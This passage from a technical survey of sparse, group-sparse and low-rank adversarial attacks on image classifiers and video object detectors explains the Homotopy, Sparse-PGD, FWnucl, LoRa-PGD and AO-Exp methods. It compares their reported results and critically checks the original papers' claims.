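A value between 0 and 1 contributes at most ¼ to this sum, and exactly ¼ only at 0 or 1, so the two conditions together allow the same choices as the original rule. The first condition describes a box, and the second describes a sphere through all the box's corners. ADMM can give each shape its own copy of m, because moving a point into the box or onto the sphere each takes a single formula.

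SAPF chooses single pixels by default, but Fan and colleagues point out that the factorisation can also take constraints on groups.

A later test found little of the expected advantage from optimising positions and magnitudes together rather than picking pixels by a fixed rule. In *AdvMask*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with SAPF and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack set to change about the same number of elements. Both attacks always succeeded. With about 325 changed elements, SAPF had an ℓ2 size of 0.52 and a largest change of 0.085, compared with 0.54 and 0.068 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With about 135 elements, SAPF was slightly worse on both measures. JSMA, limited to changes of 8/255, changed 441 elements and succeeded on only 78.9 per cent of the images.

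### The Homotopy attack: lowering the price of a change

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, returned to penalties but used the counts themselves. Their attack minimises the classifier's loss plus λ‖δ‖₀, with a limit ε on each change. Like the group penalty, the ℓ0 count has a simple proximal operator. The attack takes a gradient step with step size 1/K to a point s, clips s to the limits to get s̄, and keeps the clipped change to element i if

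sᵢ² − (s̄ᵢ − sᵢ)² > 2λ/K

Otherwise the element returns to its original value. The left-hand side is the same gain that PGD₀ computes for each pixel. PGD₀ keeps the k largest gains, however small they are, while the Homotopy attack keeps every gain above a threshold.

For groups, the attack penalises ‖δ‖₂,₀ instead and compares the sum of the gains in a group with the same threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and the clipping changes nothing. The group of size 0.5 from the earlier example has a gain of 0.25, so it stays unchanged, whereas the group penalty would shrink it to 0.3. The group of size 0.15 has a gain of 0.0225, and both rules set it to zero.

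The name refers to the way the attack chooses λ. Instead of trying many fixed weights, it starts with a high one and relaxes it:

1. Find a λ just high enough that a first step from δ = 0 leaves almost nothing changed.
2. Run an accelerated version of the proximal method, which extrapolates from earlier steps and rejects extrapolations that make the objective worse.
3. If the attack has not succeeded, lower λ and repeat step 2 from the current perturbation.

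Each stage starts from a sparse solution and needs to add only a few elements. But even a small decrease in λ can add thousands at once, so Zhu and colleagues limit how many each stage can add.

A further step helps when the attack is stuck but has not fully used the elements it has already chosen, for example when 100 elements may each change by 0.05 but change by only 0.02 on average. Instead of adding more elements, the attack runs ordinary gradient descent on the ones it has, with almost all the weight on the classifier's loss.

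These two additions matter more than the gradual relaxation of λ. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, searching for a single fixed λ changed 283 elements, relaxing λ alone changed 223, and the full attack changed 168. On ImageNet, relaxing λ alone did worse than the search, changing 16,343 elements compared with 13,582, while the full attack changed 2,889.

The next table gives Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, averaged over nine target classes. All four attacks succeeded every time, and the largest change they made was close to 0.05 on average.

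| Data set | Attack | ℓ0 (elements) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GreedyFool | 289 | 10.0 | 0.61 | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SAPF | 518 | 7.5 | 0.36 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 546 | 8.3 | 0.50 | 143 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Homotopy | 165 | 8.0 | 0.58 | 23 s |
| ImageNet | GreedyFool | 10,837 | 291 | 3.18 | 71 s |
| ImageNet | SAPF | 54,743 | 117 | 0.98 | 1,590 s |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 55,410 | 136 | 1.14 | 2,243 s |
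| ImageNet | Homotopy | 2,706 | 112 | 2.13 | 517 s |

The Homotopy attack changes by far the fewest elements. It is four to six times as fast as StrAttack, which has to rerun its whole optimisation with different weights, though GreedyFool is faster still. On CIFAR-10, the Homotopy attack changes its chosen elements by 0.048 on average, almost the maximum of 0.05, while StrAttack changes its elements by 0.015.

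This table also shows that on ImageNet, StrAttack changes twenty times as many elements as the Homotopy attack. The individual changes are fainter and their ℓ2 norm is about half as large, but their total absolute change, the ℓ1 norm, is larger.

The comparison is not entirely fair to StrAttack. Zhu and colleagues state that StrAttack has no limit on the largest change, although its objective contains one, and they tuned its other parameters until the average came close to 0.05. They also compare the attacks by the number of changed elements, which StrAttack does not try to minimise, rather than by the number of changed groups.

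They report group counts only for their own attack. Its group version can use any partition of the image, such as superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

| Data set | Groups in the image | Groups changed | ℓ0 (elements) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 5.5 | 502 | 19.4 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 423 | 8.7 | 7,711 | 293 | 3.46 |

The group version confines its changes to very few regions, but it changes about three times as many elements as the single-element version on both data sets, and the ℓ1 norm of its perturbation is about two and a half times as large. Grouping the changes does not make them fainter in this attack, as the elements still move by nearly the maximum.

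The groups in the table must also have had very different sizes. If 80 groups divided a CIFAR-10 image equally, each would hold about 38 elements, and 5.5 groups could hold at most 211 changes. The attack changed 502 elements, so it must have picked mostly large groups. This is expected because the group count treats large and small groups the same, so an attack can change a large area and still have a low group count.

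### Sparse-PGD with a mask over groups

Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD to groups so that an attacker can set an exact budget of rows, patches or other shapes. They define the size of a perturbation as the smallest number of groups that cover all its changed pixels. A single 3 × 3 patch therefore has size 1, whereas the sliding-window count that Sadiku and colleagues use would usually give 25.

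Finding the smallest cover is hard, so Sparse-PGD counts the groups it has selected instead. This count is never less than the number of groups in the smallest cover, so the attack never exceeds its budget. In simulations with fewer than five 3 × 3 patches, the smallest cover had on average more than 95 per cent as many groups as the selection.

The attack keeps a score for every possible position of the shape, such as the 900 positions of a 3 × 3 patch in a CIFAR-10 image. It selects the highest-scoring positions, uses a transposed convolution to add the shape to a pixel mask at each one, and reduces any value above 1 to 1. In a row of six pixels, a shape three pixels long has four possible positions. Selecting the first two gives (1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0), which the attack reduces to (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

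To update the score of each position, the attack adds up the derivatives of the mask pixels that the shape covers there. If the derivatives for six mask pixels are (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0) and the shape is a row of three pixels, the four possible positions get sums of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the third position's score rises most. The magnitudes, the two kinds of gradient and the random restarts work as they do for single pixels. The shape can be a row, a square, a star or a letter, and with a shape of one pixel the method is the same as the original attack.

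The next table shows robust accuracy under Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Allowed change | Pixels | Standard network | Trained on single pixels | Trained on this shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 1.0% | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 1.9% | 46.9% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 56.0% |
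| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 4.6% | 10.6% | 35.8% |

A standard network has almost no protection against any of these shapes. Training on a given shape helps considerably, but one 5 × 5 patch still fools the CIFAR-10 network trained this way on more than a third of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

Grouping pixels also changes which attack is strongest. With single pixels, Sparse-RS was much better than Sparse-PGD against the network trained on sparse perturbations. With two 3 × 3 patches, Sparse-PGD is stronger. It reduces that network's accuracy to 46.9 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for a version of Sparse-RS that Zhong and Liu adapted to shapes. One possible reason is that errors in the derivatives of single pixels partly cancel when Sparse-PGD adds them up over a patch.

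The fourth column implies that the earlier single-pixel attacks missed many adversarial examples within their budget. Zhong and Liu take it as a sign that a network trained on one type of perturbation is vulnerable to types it has not seen, but two 3 × 3 patches contain 18 pixels, so a budget of 20 single pixels also allows every such perturbation. The ensemble of patch attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.7 per cent. The ensemble for 20 single pixels left what appears to be the same network at 61.7 per cent, or 56.3 per cent when combined with GRS.

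On ImageNet-100 the difference is much greater. The sparse-trained network's robust accuracy was 61.2 per cent when the ensemble could change up to 200 single pixels, but 10.0 per cent when it could change two 10 × 10 patches, which also total 200 pixels. Training on scattered pixels may teach a network to ignore isolated changes, so that each pixel of a patch has little effect until most of the patch is in place. A search that adds or swaps pixels by their individual effects would then rarely find a patch. Restricting the search to patches excludes nearly all the allowed perturbations but makes the remaining ones far easier to find.

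Zhong and Liu also limited how much each element may change, to create what they call adversarial watermarks. They tested these on a standard ImageNet-100 network with 83.0 per cent accuracy. A circle of 208 pixels cut accuracy to 8.8 per cent when each element could change by up to 64/255, but only to 44.2 per cent when the limit was 8/255. Faint changes can be enough if the shape is large, since a letter A of 1,747 pixels cut accuracy to 2.0 per cent even at 8/255.

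### The cost of fixing the groups in advance

All these attacks require the groups to be chosen in advance, and a poor choice can give a good perturbation a large penalty. Suppose the most effective change to a greyscale image is to brighten a 2 × 2 spot by 0.2. If the spot coincides with one of StrAttack's 2 × 2 groups, the group has size 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4. If the spot lies one pixel further right and one pixel lower, it covers one pixel in each of four groups, and the penalty doubles to 0.8 although the spot is brightened by the same amount. A single shrinkage step with threshold 0.2 would halve the change in the first case and erase it in the second.

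The size of the groups also matters. A 13 × 13 block has 169 pixels, and once the attack has changed a few of them, the penalty does little to discourage changes to the rest. Smaller blocks would follow the outline of an object more closely, but the attack would then need many neighbouring blocks, each penalised separately. The group penalty favours using few groups, whether or not they are next to each other.

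Overlapping windows soften the boundaries, but they require StrAttack to keep a full copy of the perturbation for every window. Xu and colleagues report results with overlapping windows for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. Sparse-PGD avoids both the grid and the copies, since its shapes can start at any pixel and it stores only one score per position. However, each run still uses one shape of one size, so an attacker who does not know whether a classifier is more vulnerable to a row, a large patch or two small ones has to run the attack once for each.

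## Nuclear-norm attacks: low rank in place of few pixels

StrAttack's penalty for a 2 × 2 spot doubles when the spot straddles its grid. The nuclear norm doesn't use a grid, and its value for the spot is the same wherever the spot lies, because it measures how simple the pattern of changes is. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) proposed attacks that limit the nuclear norm of the changes in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*. They developed the method, FWnucl, in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) and in a journal paper, *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

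### Singular values and rank

One colour channel of a perturbation is a matrix with one number per pixel. Multiplying a list of row weights a by a list of column weights b gives a matrix called an outer product, written abᵀ. For example, row weights (1, 2, 0) and column weights (3, 1) give the rows (3, 1), (6, 2) and (0, 0), which are all multiples of (3, 1). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so a nonzero outer product has rank one.

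The singular value decomposition finds such a sum:

M = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Every u and v has Euclidean length 1, the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the amounts of each pattern in the matrix, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which is also their ℓ1 norm. Limiting it favours few non-zero singular values, just as limiting the ordinary ℓ1 norm favours few non-zero elements. The matrix's ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so the nuclear norm is always at least as large, and the two are equal only for matrices of rank one or zero.

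The table applies these measures to four perturbations of a 32 × 32 greyscale image.

| Perturbation | Pixels changed | Rank | ℓ2 | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.05 | 1,024 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The 32 pixels on the diagonal by 0.05 | 32 | 32 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| A 2 × 2 spot by 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The four corners of the image by 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A change to the whole image can have the same nuclear norm as a thin diagonal line, although the line changes 1/32 as many pixels. The norm also doesn't depend on whether the changed pixels are neighbours, because shuffling the rows or columns of a matrix leaves its singular values the same. The four corners therefore have the same nuclear norm as the compact spot.

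### The LMO of the nuclear ball

A Frank-Wolfe attack needs the allowed perturbation V that lowers the linear estimate of the loss the most. Let G be the gradient for one channel and ρ the limit on the nuclear norm. The perturbation −s·abᵀ, with a and b of length 1, has nuclear norm s and changes the estimate by −s·aᵀGb. The largest possible value of aᵀGb is σ₁, the leading singular value of G, which the attack gets by choosing a = u₁ and b = v₁. Any other allowed V is a sum of outer products that share the budget ρ, and none of them gains more than σ₁ per unit. The LMO's answer is therefore

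V = −ρ·u₁v₁ᵀ

with a predicted fall in the loss of ρσ₁. Two small gradients show what this means for the number of changed pixels when ρ = 1. Semicolons separate the rows.

| Gradient | Singular values | LMO's answer | Predicted fall | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0; 0, 1) | 3 and 1 | (−1, 0; 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1; 1, 1) | 2 and 0 | (−½, −½; −½, −½) | 2 | 4 |

Both answers have rank one, but the first changes a single pixel and the second changes every pixel. On the ℓ1 ball, the LMO would change one pixel in either case, and the predicted fall for the second gradient would be only 1. A nuclear step leaves a pixel unchanged only if its row weight or column weight is zero. The gradients of real networks rarely produce exact zeros, so a single step usually changes almost the whole image.

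The LMO needs only the leading pair u₁ and v₁, which we can find by repeated multiplication. For the first gradient, starting with v = (1, 1) and repeatedly multiplying by GᵀG gives (9, 1), then (81, 1), then (729, 1). The direction quickly approaches (1, 0). Kazemi and colleagues suggest the Lanczos algorithm, a faster relative of this procedure. PGD would need to project onto the nuclear ball at every step, which requires all the singular values and vectors.

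In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024), ordinary PGD took 0.72 seconds for a batch of 100 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50. Decomposing the finished perturbations once to reduce their rank raised the total to 3.17 seconds. On a much larger network, where computing gradients takes most of the time, the same decomposition raised the total only from 9.9 to 12.2 seconds.

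### How FWnucl works

FWnucl is a white-box attack, untargeted in most of its tests. It runs the basic Frank-Wolfe method over the nuclear ball. The step fraction γ comes from either a line search or a formula that divides the Frank-Wolfe gap by K·‖V − δ‖₂², where K bounds how quickly the gradient changes.

After the last iteration, the attack clips the image to the valid pixel range. Each step adds at most one outer product per channel, so T steps produce a rank of at most T in each channel. For the 20 steps that Kazemi and colleagues often use, the bound is 20 out of a possible 32 on CIFAR-10, which is not very low.

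The final clipping can also increase the perturbation's rank and nuclear norm. Suppose the attack tries to darken all four pixels of the second example by ½, but the last one is already black. Clipping leaves (−½, −½; −½, 0), which has rank two and a nuclear norm of 1.12, above the limit of 1. This may explain why the successful perturbations on MNIST, where most pixels are fully black or white, had an average nuclear norm of 1.26 at a radius of 1.

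For colour images, the radius apparently applies to each channel separately. Kazemi and colleagues report CIFAR-10 perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 1.64 and a nuclear norm of 1.01, which is impossible unless the nuclear norm is averaged over the three channels. A radius of 1 would then allow an ℓ2 size of up to √3, or about 1.73.

As the radius grows, the attacked image begins to look blurred. Judging by eye, Kazemi and colleagues could not tell CIFAR-10 images attacked with a radius of 1 from the originals, and they found that the changes to ImageNet images become visible at a radius of 10. They illustrate the blur with a CIFAR-10 image at radii from 5 to 30, although the network already misclassified it at 3. They argue that people would mistake such a blur for an ordinary flaw in the picture.

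The nuclear norm alone does not ensure a blur. A checkerboard of light and dark pixels changes sharply from each pixel to the next, but it has rank one. The smooth appearance must come from the networks' gradients as well as the norm, and it may not carry over to every model.

### Putting each step into one group

Kazemi and colleagues also proposed a version that confines the changes to parts of the image. It divides the image into groups, for example by segmenting it into objects, and limits the sum of the groups' nuclear norms:

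Σ_G ‖δ_G‖_* ≤ ρ

Here ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm. The LMO puts the whole step into the group whose gradient has the largest leading singular value, so after T steps, at most T groups contain changes. This is the group-level counterpart of the ℓ1 ball, where each step changes one element.

All three papers print a slightly different rule, which picks the group whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm. Suppose group A has the gradient (3, 0; 0, 1) and group B has (2.5, 0; 0, 2.5). The printed rule picks B, whose nuclear norm is 5, over A, whose nuclear norm is 4. But a rank-one step can use only one singular value, so with a radius of 1 it lowers the estimated loss by 3 in A and by 2.5 in B. An attack that follows the printed rule stays within its limit but does not always take the best step.

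A weighted version multiplies each group's nuclear norm by a weight w_G. The LMO then picks the group with the largest σ₁/w_G and takes a step of size ρ/w_G there. If A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, the ratios are 1.5 and 2.5, so the LMO picks B. An attacker can give smooth regions high weights, which keeps changes there small and shifts the perturbation to textured regions, where people notice it less.

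### Results against adversarially trained networks

Kazemi and colleagues tested FWnucl on networks defended by ME-Net or by adversarial training against PGD with an ℓ∞ limit. ME-Net hides random pixels and reconstructs the image with a low-rank method, on the assumption that natural images are close to low rank and adversarial perturbations are not. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. FWnucl and PGD ran for 20 steps, and PGD and FGSM could change each element by up to 8/255.

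| Network and defence | No attack | FWnucl, radius 1 | FWnucl, radius 3 | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 81.3% | 44.3% | 3.1% | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 85.1% | 43.2% | 2.8% | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 87.0% | 41.0% | 2.6% | 53.0% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-18, ME-Net | 93.5% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 44.8% |
| WideResNet, ME-Net | 95.3% | 40.1% | 16.0% | 12.7% | 59.3% |
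| ResNet-50, ME-Net | 92.1% | 47.7% | 17.8% | 9.1% | 58.5% |

At a radius of 3, FWnucl almost completely defeats the adversarially trained networks, but its perturbations are larger. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the 2021 preprint reports an average ℓ2 size of 1.38 for FWnucl at radius 1 and 3.37 at radius 3, compared with 1.68 for PGD. The comparison with PGD is fairer at radius 1, where FWnucl is stronger by 6 to 12 points and its perturbations on the ResNet-18 are smaller on average.

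PGD was stronger than FWnucl on two of the three ME-Net networks, even at radius 3, although ME-Net should be especially vulnerable to low-rank perturbations if its assumption is correct. On MNIST, adversarially trained networks kept at least 92.8 per cent accuracy under every attack compared.

The most favourable results come from ImageNet. The next table covers 1,000 images and a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Without an attack, the model is 66.7 per cent accurate. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Sizes and similarities are averages over successful attacks.

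| Attack | Accuracy | ℓ2 | Nuclear norm | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1 | 51.6% | 1.45 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| FWnucl, radius 3 | 24.9% | 3.62 | 2.9 | 0.99 |
| FWnucl, radius 5 | 11.0% | 5.31 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 30.7% | 11.57 | 59.1 | 0.90 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 25.2% | 11.76 | 61.0 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack, 16/255 | 2.9% | 23.11 | 120.4 | 0.72 |

FWnucl with a radius of 3 lowers accuracy about as much as AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, but its perturbations are less than a third as large in ℓ2 norm. Kazemi and colleagues write that accuracy is 23 per cent lower under FWnucl here, but their table shows a difference of 0.3 points.

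On 4,000 ImageNet images, FWnucl with a radius of 5 reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.17 per cent, and PGD with a limit of 2/255 reduced it to 0.2 per cent. The perturbations had ℓ2 sizes of 1.68 and 2.53, respectively.

FWnucl also worked well against more recent defences on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images, kept 1.7 per cent accuracy under FWnucl with a radius of 3 and 16.3 per cent under AutoAttack with a limit of 16/255. SSIM was about the same for the two attacks (0.89 and 0.88).

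This comparison probably favours AutoAttack. The reported average ℓ2 size of its perturbations at 8/255 is 0.54, but changing every element by 8/255 gives a size of 1.74. AutoAttack broke about 32 per cent of the images, and 32 per cent of 1.74 is 0.56, close to the reported average. The averages therefore seem to count the images it failed to break as having zero perturbation, which would also raise AutoAttack's SSIM.

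### The comparison with ℓ2 attacks

The networks in the previous tables were trained to resist small changes to every element, which are the changes ℓ∞ attacks make. FWnucl may therefore outperform those attacks because the training did not cover its kind of perturbation. The results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks support this. This network is 90 per cent accurate without an attack, and the table covers 1,000 images.

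| Attack | Accuracy | ℓ2 | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1 | 32.6% | 1.64 | 1.01 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 limit of 1 | 33.7% | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 24.2% | 1.68 | 4.10 |

To reduce accuracy to the same level as the ℓ2 attack, FWnucl needs a perturbation that is 64 per cent larger in ℓ2 norm but only half as large in nuclear norm. Each attack keeps its perturbation small in the norm that it limits. On the full test set, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 9.6 per cent with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, which is below FWnucl's 1.64. Here even the ℓ∞ attack lowered accuracy more than FWnucl did at about the same ℓ2 size.

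The 2020 preprint argues that nuclear-norm attacks challenge defences with proofs of robustness, because those proofs cover only ℓp limits. This argument is weak for ℓ2 proofs, because a perturbation's ℓ2 size never exceeds its total nuclear norm. A proof for all perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.25 therefore also covers all those with a total nuclear norm of up to 0.25.

The journal paper tests networks with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove that the majority answer stays the same within some ℓ2 radius. For a ResNet-18, the proven accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 was 52.3 per cent, and accuracy under FWnucl with a radius of 0.25 was 48.7 per cent. The lower accuracy under attack does not contradict the proof if the FWnucl radius applies to each channel separately, since the ℓ2 size of the whole perturbation can then reach 0.43.

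Training on FWnucl examples helped against FWnucl on CIFAR-10. Against an attack with radius 1.5, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 28.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.1 per cent after ℓ∞ training and 11.5 per cent after ℓ2 training. Its accuracy without an attack was 79.6 per cent, ten points below that of the ℓ2-trained network. On MNIST, with a radius of 3, networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks resisted FWnucl better than networks trained on FWnucl examples.

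The perturbations transferred poorly. Among three ImageNet networks, perturbations made on one fooled another on 11.7 to 18.2 per cent of the images.

### Does FWnucl belong among the sparse attacks?

Later papers usually treat the nuclear-norm attack as a sparse attack. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) lists it with StrAttack and the Homotopy attack as a group-wise method. Sadiku and colleagues also compare it with group-sparse attacks, and *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) describes its perturbations as sparse.

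Kazemi and colleagues argue that a defence might work only because the usual perturbations lack a certain structure, so researchers should test it against perturbations with many kinds of structure. They also want perturbations that may be visible but don't look suspicious, which ℓp limits describe badly. Although it was not their main aim, they also present the method in the journal paper as a competitor to sparse attacks, and the pixel counts reported there can be used to check this claim. The MNIST network is a LeNet with 99.5 per cent accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 network is the ResNet-18 from the previous table. The CornerSearch results are for the version that hides its changes in textured areas.

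| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST pixels changed | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1 | 96.3% | 466 | 32.6% | 1,022 |
| Group version, radius 1 | 97.0% | 55 | 74.5% | 148 |
| Group version, radius 3 | 77.0% | 71 | 34.6% | 225 |
| Group version, radius 5 | 44.0% | 90 | 17.6% | 297 |
| StrAttack | 98.0% | 462 | 57.8% | 1,011 |
| CornerSearch | 90.7% | 32 | 47.9% | 906 |

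Plain FWnucl changes practically every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, so it is not sparse in pixels. By contrast, the Frank-Wolfe attack on the ℓ1 ball that Korotkova and Katrutsa tested changed about three elements in ten steps.

The group version is sparse. On CIFAR-10, it needs a radius of 3 to do about as much damage as the plain version does with a radius of 1, but it changes less than a quarter of the pixels. Its perturbation has a larger ℓ2 norm, 2.02 compared with 1.64. Papers that class "FWnucl" as group-wise sparse are right only about the group version.

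Kazemi and colleagues claim that the group version is sparser than the competing attacks. On MNIST this is wrong, because CornerSearch changed fewer pixels at every setting. On CIFAR-10, something must have gone wrong in the runs of the competing attacks. Their largest change to an element averaged more than 2, but pixel values between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so those runs probably used a different scale. CornerSearch also changed 906 pixels, though Croce and Hein had limited it to 100.

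The journal paper reports that PGD changed almost 11 times as many pixels as plain FWnucl on ImageNet, which seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 counts. Rounding is one possible explanation. If a perturbation with a nuclear norm of 1 spreads evenly over a 224 × 224 channel, each pixel changes by 1/224, about one step on the 0–255 scale. Many weaker changes would round to zero when the image is stored in that format.

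### Fixing the rank directly

Savostianova and colleagues limit the rank itself. Their attack, LoRa-PGD, writes each channel of the perturbation as a product UV, where U has r columns and V has r rows. The product can't have a rank above r, so the attack needs no decomposition. It updates U and V along their gradients and rescales the product to the allowed size, though clipping to the pixel range can still raise the rank above r. For a CIFAR-10 channel, U and V hold 192 numbers at r = 3, compared with 1,024 for the full channel. At r = 16, half the full rank, they also hold 1,024.

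The table gives accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images after ten attack steps. In the middle columns, all perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. In the last two columns, the LoRa-PGD perturbation has the same nuclear norm as the PGD perturbation.

| Attack | Standard network, equal ℓ2 | Adversarially trained, equal ℓ2 | Standard network, equal nuclear norm | Adversarially trained, equal nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
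| PGD, full rank | 1.8% | 85.0% | 1.8% | 85.0% |
| LoRa-PGD, half rank | 1.7% | 86.1% | 0.1% | 82.2% |
| LoRa-PGD, a tenth of full rank | 8.0% | 88.6% | 0.2% | 71.8% |

The lowest-rank attack is the weakest when all attacks have the same ℓ2 size. Low-rank attacks do much better when the nuclear norms are equal instead, which Savostianova and colleagues attribute to hitting the most sensitive singular directions. A simpler explanation is that low-rank attacks have a larger ℓ2 size at the same nuclear norm. If a perturbation spreads its nuclear norm evenly over 32 singular values, concentrating the same sum evenly in three of them makes its ℓ2 size 3.3 times larger. The experiment shows that low-rank perturbations save memory and are modestly weaker, but it doesn't show that classifiers are particularly sensitive to them.

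### Are ordinary perturbations already low-rank?

Savostianova and colleagues built LoRa-PGD after noticing that PGD changes only some of an image's singular values. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. About 70 per cent of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80 per cent on a set of bird photographs.

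This measurement is weak evidence of the perturbation's rank. Mirroring a photograph leaves its singular values unchanged, although the difference between the original and its mirror image can have a rank of up to half the width. A perturbation can likewise have a high rank and hardly affect the image's singular values.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof. To first order, the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary is a multiple of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, that is 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528. This limits the number of independent directions an attack can take from one image, but not the rank of the perturbation as a matrix, since even a single row of the Jacobian can have full rank when arranged as a picture.

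Their more direct test kept only the top 20 per cent of the singular values of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. The median ℓ2 size rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Dropping singular values can only shrink a perturbation, so they must have enlarged the truncated ones, presumably until they worked again. If so, a fifth of the singular values is enough for the attack to work when the perturbation is allowed to be 7 per cent larger.

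*SRAP* (2026) studies perturbations that protect photographs against face-swapping software. It examines the singular values of the perturbation itself and then reduces each channel to a fixed rank. Across attacks started from different random points, the leading singular directions agreed best when the comparison included about 45 directions. The closest low-rank approximation of a perturbation may not be the most effective one, so *SRAP* chooses the rank by testing the protection.

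Restricting the search to few dimensions does help black-box attackers, who have to estimate gradients from queries. Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on gradients from their own model. The attack draws its random test directions from the compressed space. For an attack that uses only the model's output labels, this reduced the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations on an ImageNet Transformer from 1.63 to 1.07. Although the search space has few dimensions, the perturbations need not have low rank as images.

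### A nuclear-norm attack on video

Jacob and colleagues use the nuclear norm to attack video, where sparsity would be a disadvantage. Their attack, AO-Exp, adds one perturbation to every frame so that an object detector, Mask R-CNN, no longer detects the people and vehicles in the video. In their example, an ℓ1 attack left flickering specks that trailed moving objects, while the nuclear-norm attack made smoother changes, mostly in the background.

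AO-Exp adds a nuclear-norm penalty with weight λ₁ and a squared ℓ2 penalty with weight λ₂ to the detector's loss. In each iteration, it combines the latest gradients with its stored singular values, decomposes the result and gets new values θᵢ. If λ₂ is negligible, it then sets each singular value of the next iterate to

zᵢ = exp(max(θᵢ − λ₁, 0)/η) − 1

where η controls the step size. With η = 1 and λ₁ = 0.1, the values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 become 1.23, 0.22 and 0. As in StrAttack's shrinkage step, anything below the threshold becomes exactly zero, but here the threshold removes patterns instead of groups of pixels. The exponential enlarges strong patterns much faster than weak ones. The final perturbation is a weighted average over the iterations. Unlike FWnucl, AO-Exp needs a full decomposition every time.

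The next table gives the number of boxes the detector drew on the attacked video, divided by the number it drew on the original. PETS 2009 contains surveillance scenes with pedestrians, and CW4C shows a road junction.

| Attack | PETS 2009, boxes left | PETS 2009, nuclear norm | CW4C, boxes left | CW4C, nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl | 1.04 | 36.5 | 0.82 | 39.4 |
| LoRa-PGD, a tenth of full rank | 0.94 | 39.6 | 0.48 | 36.1 |
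| LoRa-PGD, full rank | 0.63 | 60.3 | 0.34 | 67.9 |
| AO-Exp | 0.06 | 41.3 | 0.19 | 37.9 |
| AO-Exp, one singular value | 0.45 | 17.7 | 0.42 | 14.3 |

AO-Exp removed far more boxes than FWnucl at a similar nuclear norm, but it ran for 100 iterations and FWnucl for only 30, which may explain part of the gap. The version of AO-Exp that keeps only one singular value still removed more than half of the boxes, with less than half the nuclear norm of full AO-Exp. Jacob and colleagues assume a fixed camera. They found that the results depend heavily on the two penalty weights, which they set separately for each data set.

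## Attacks that form their own groups of pixels

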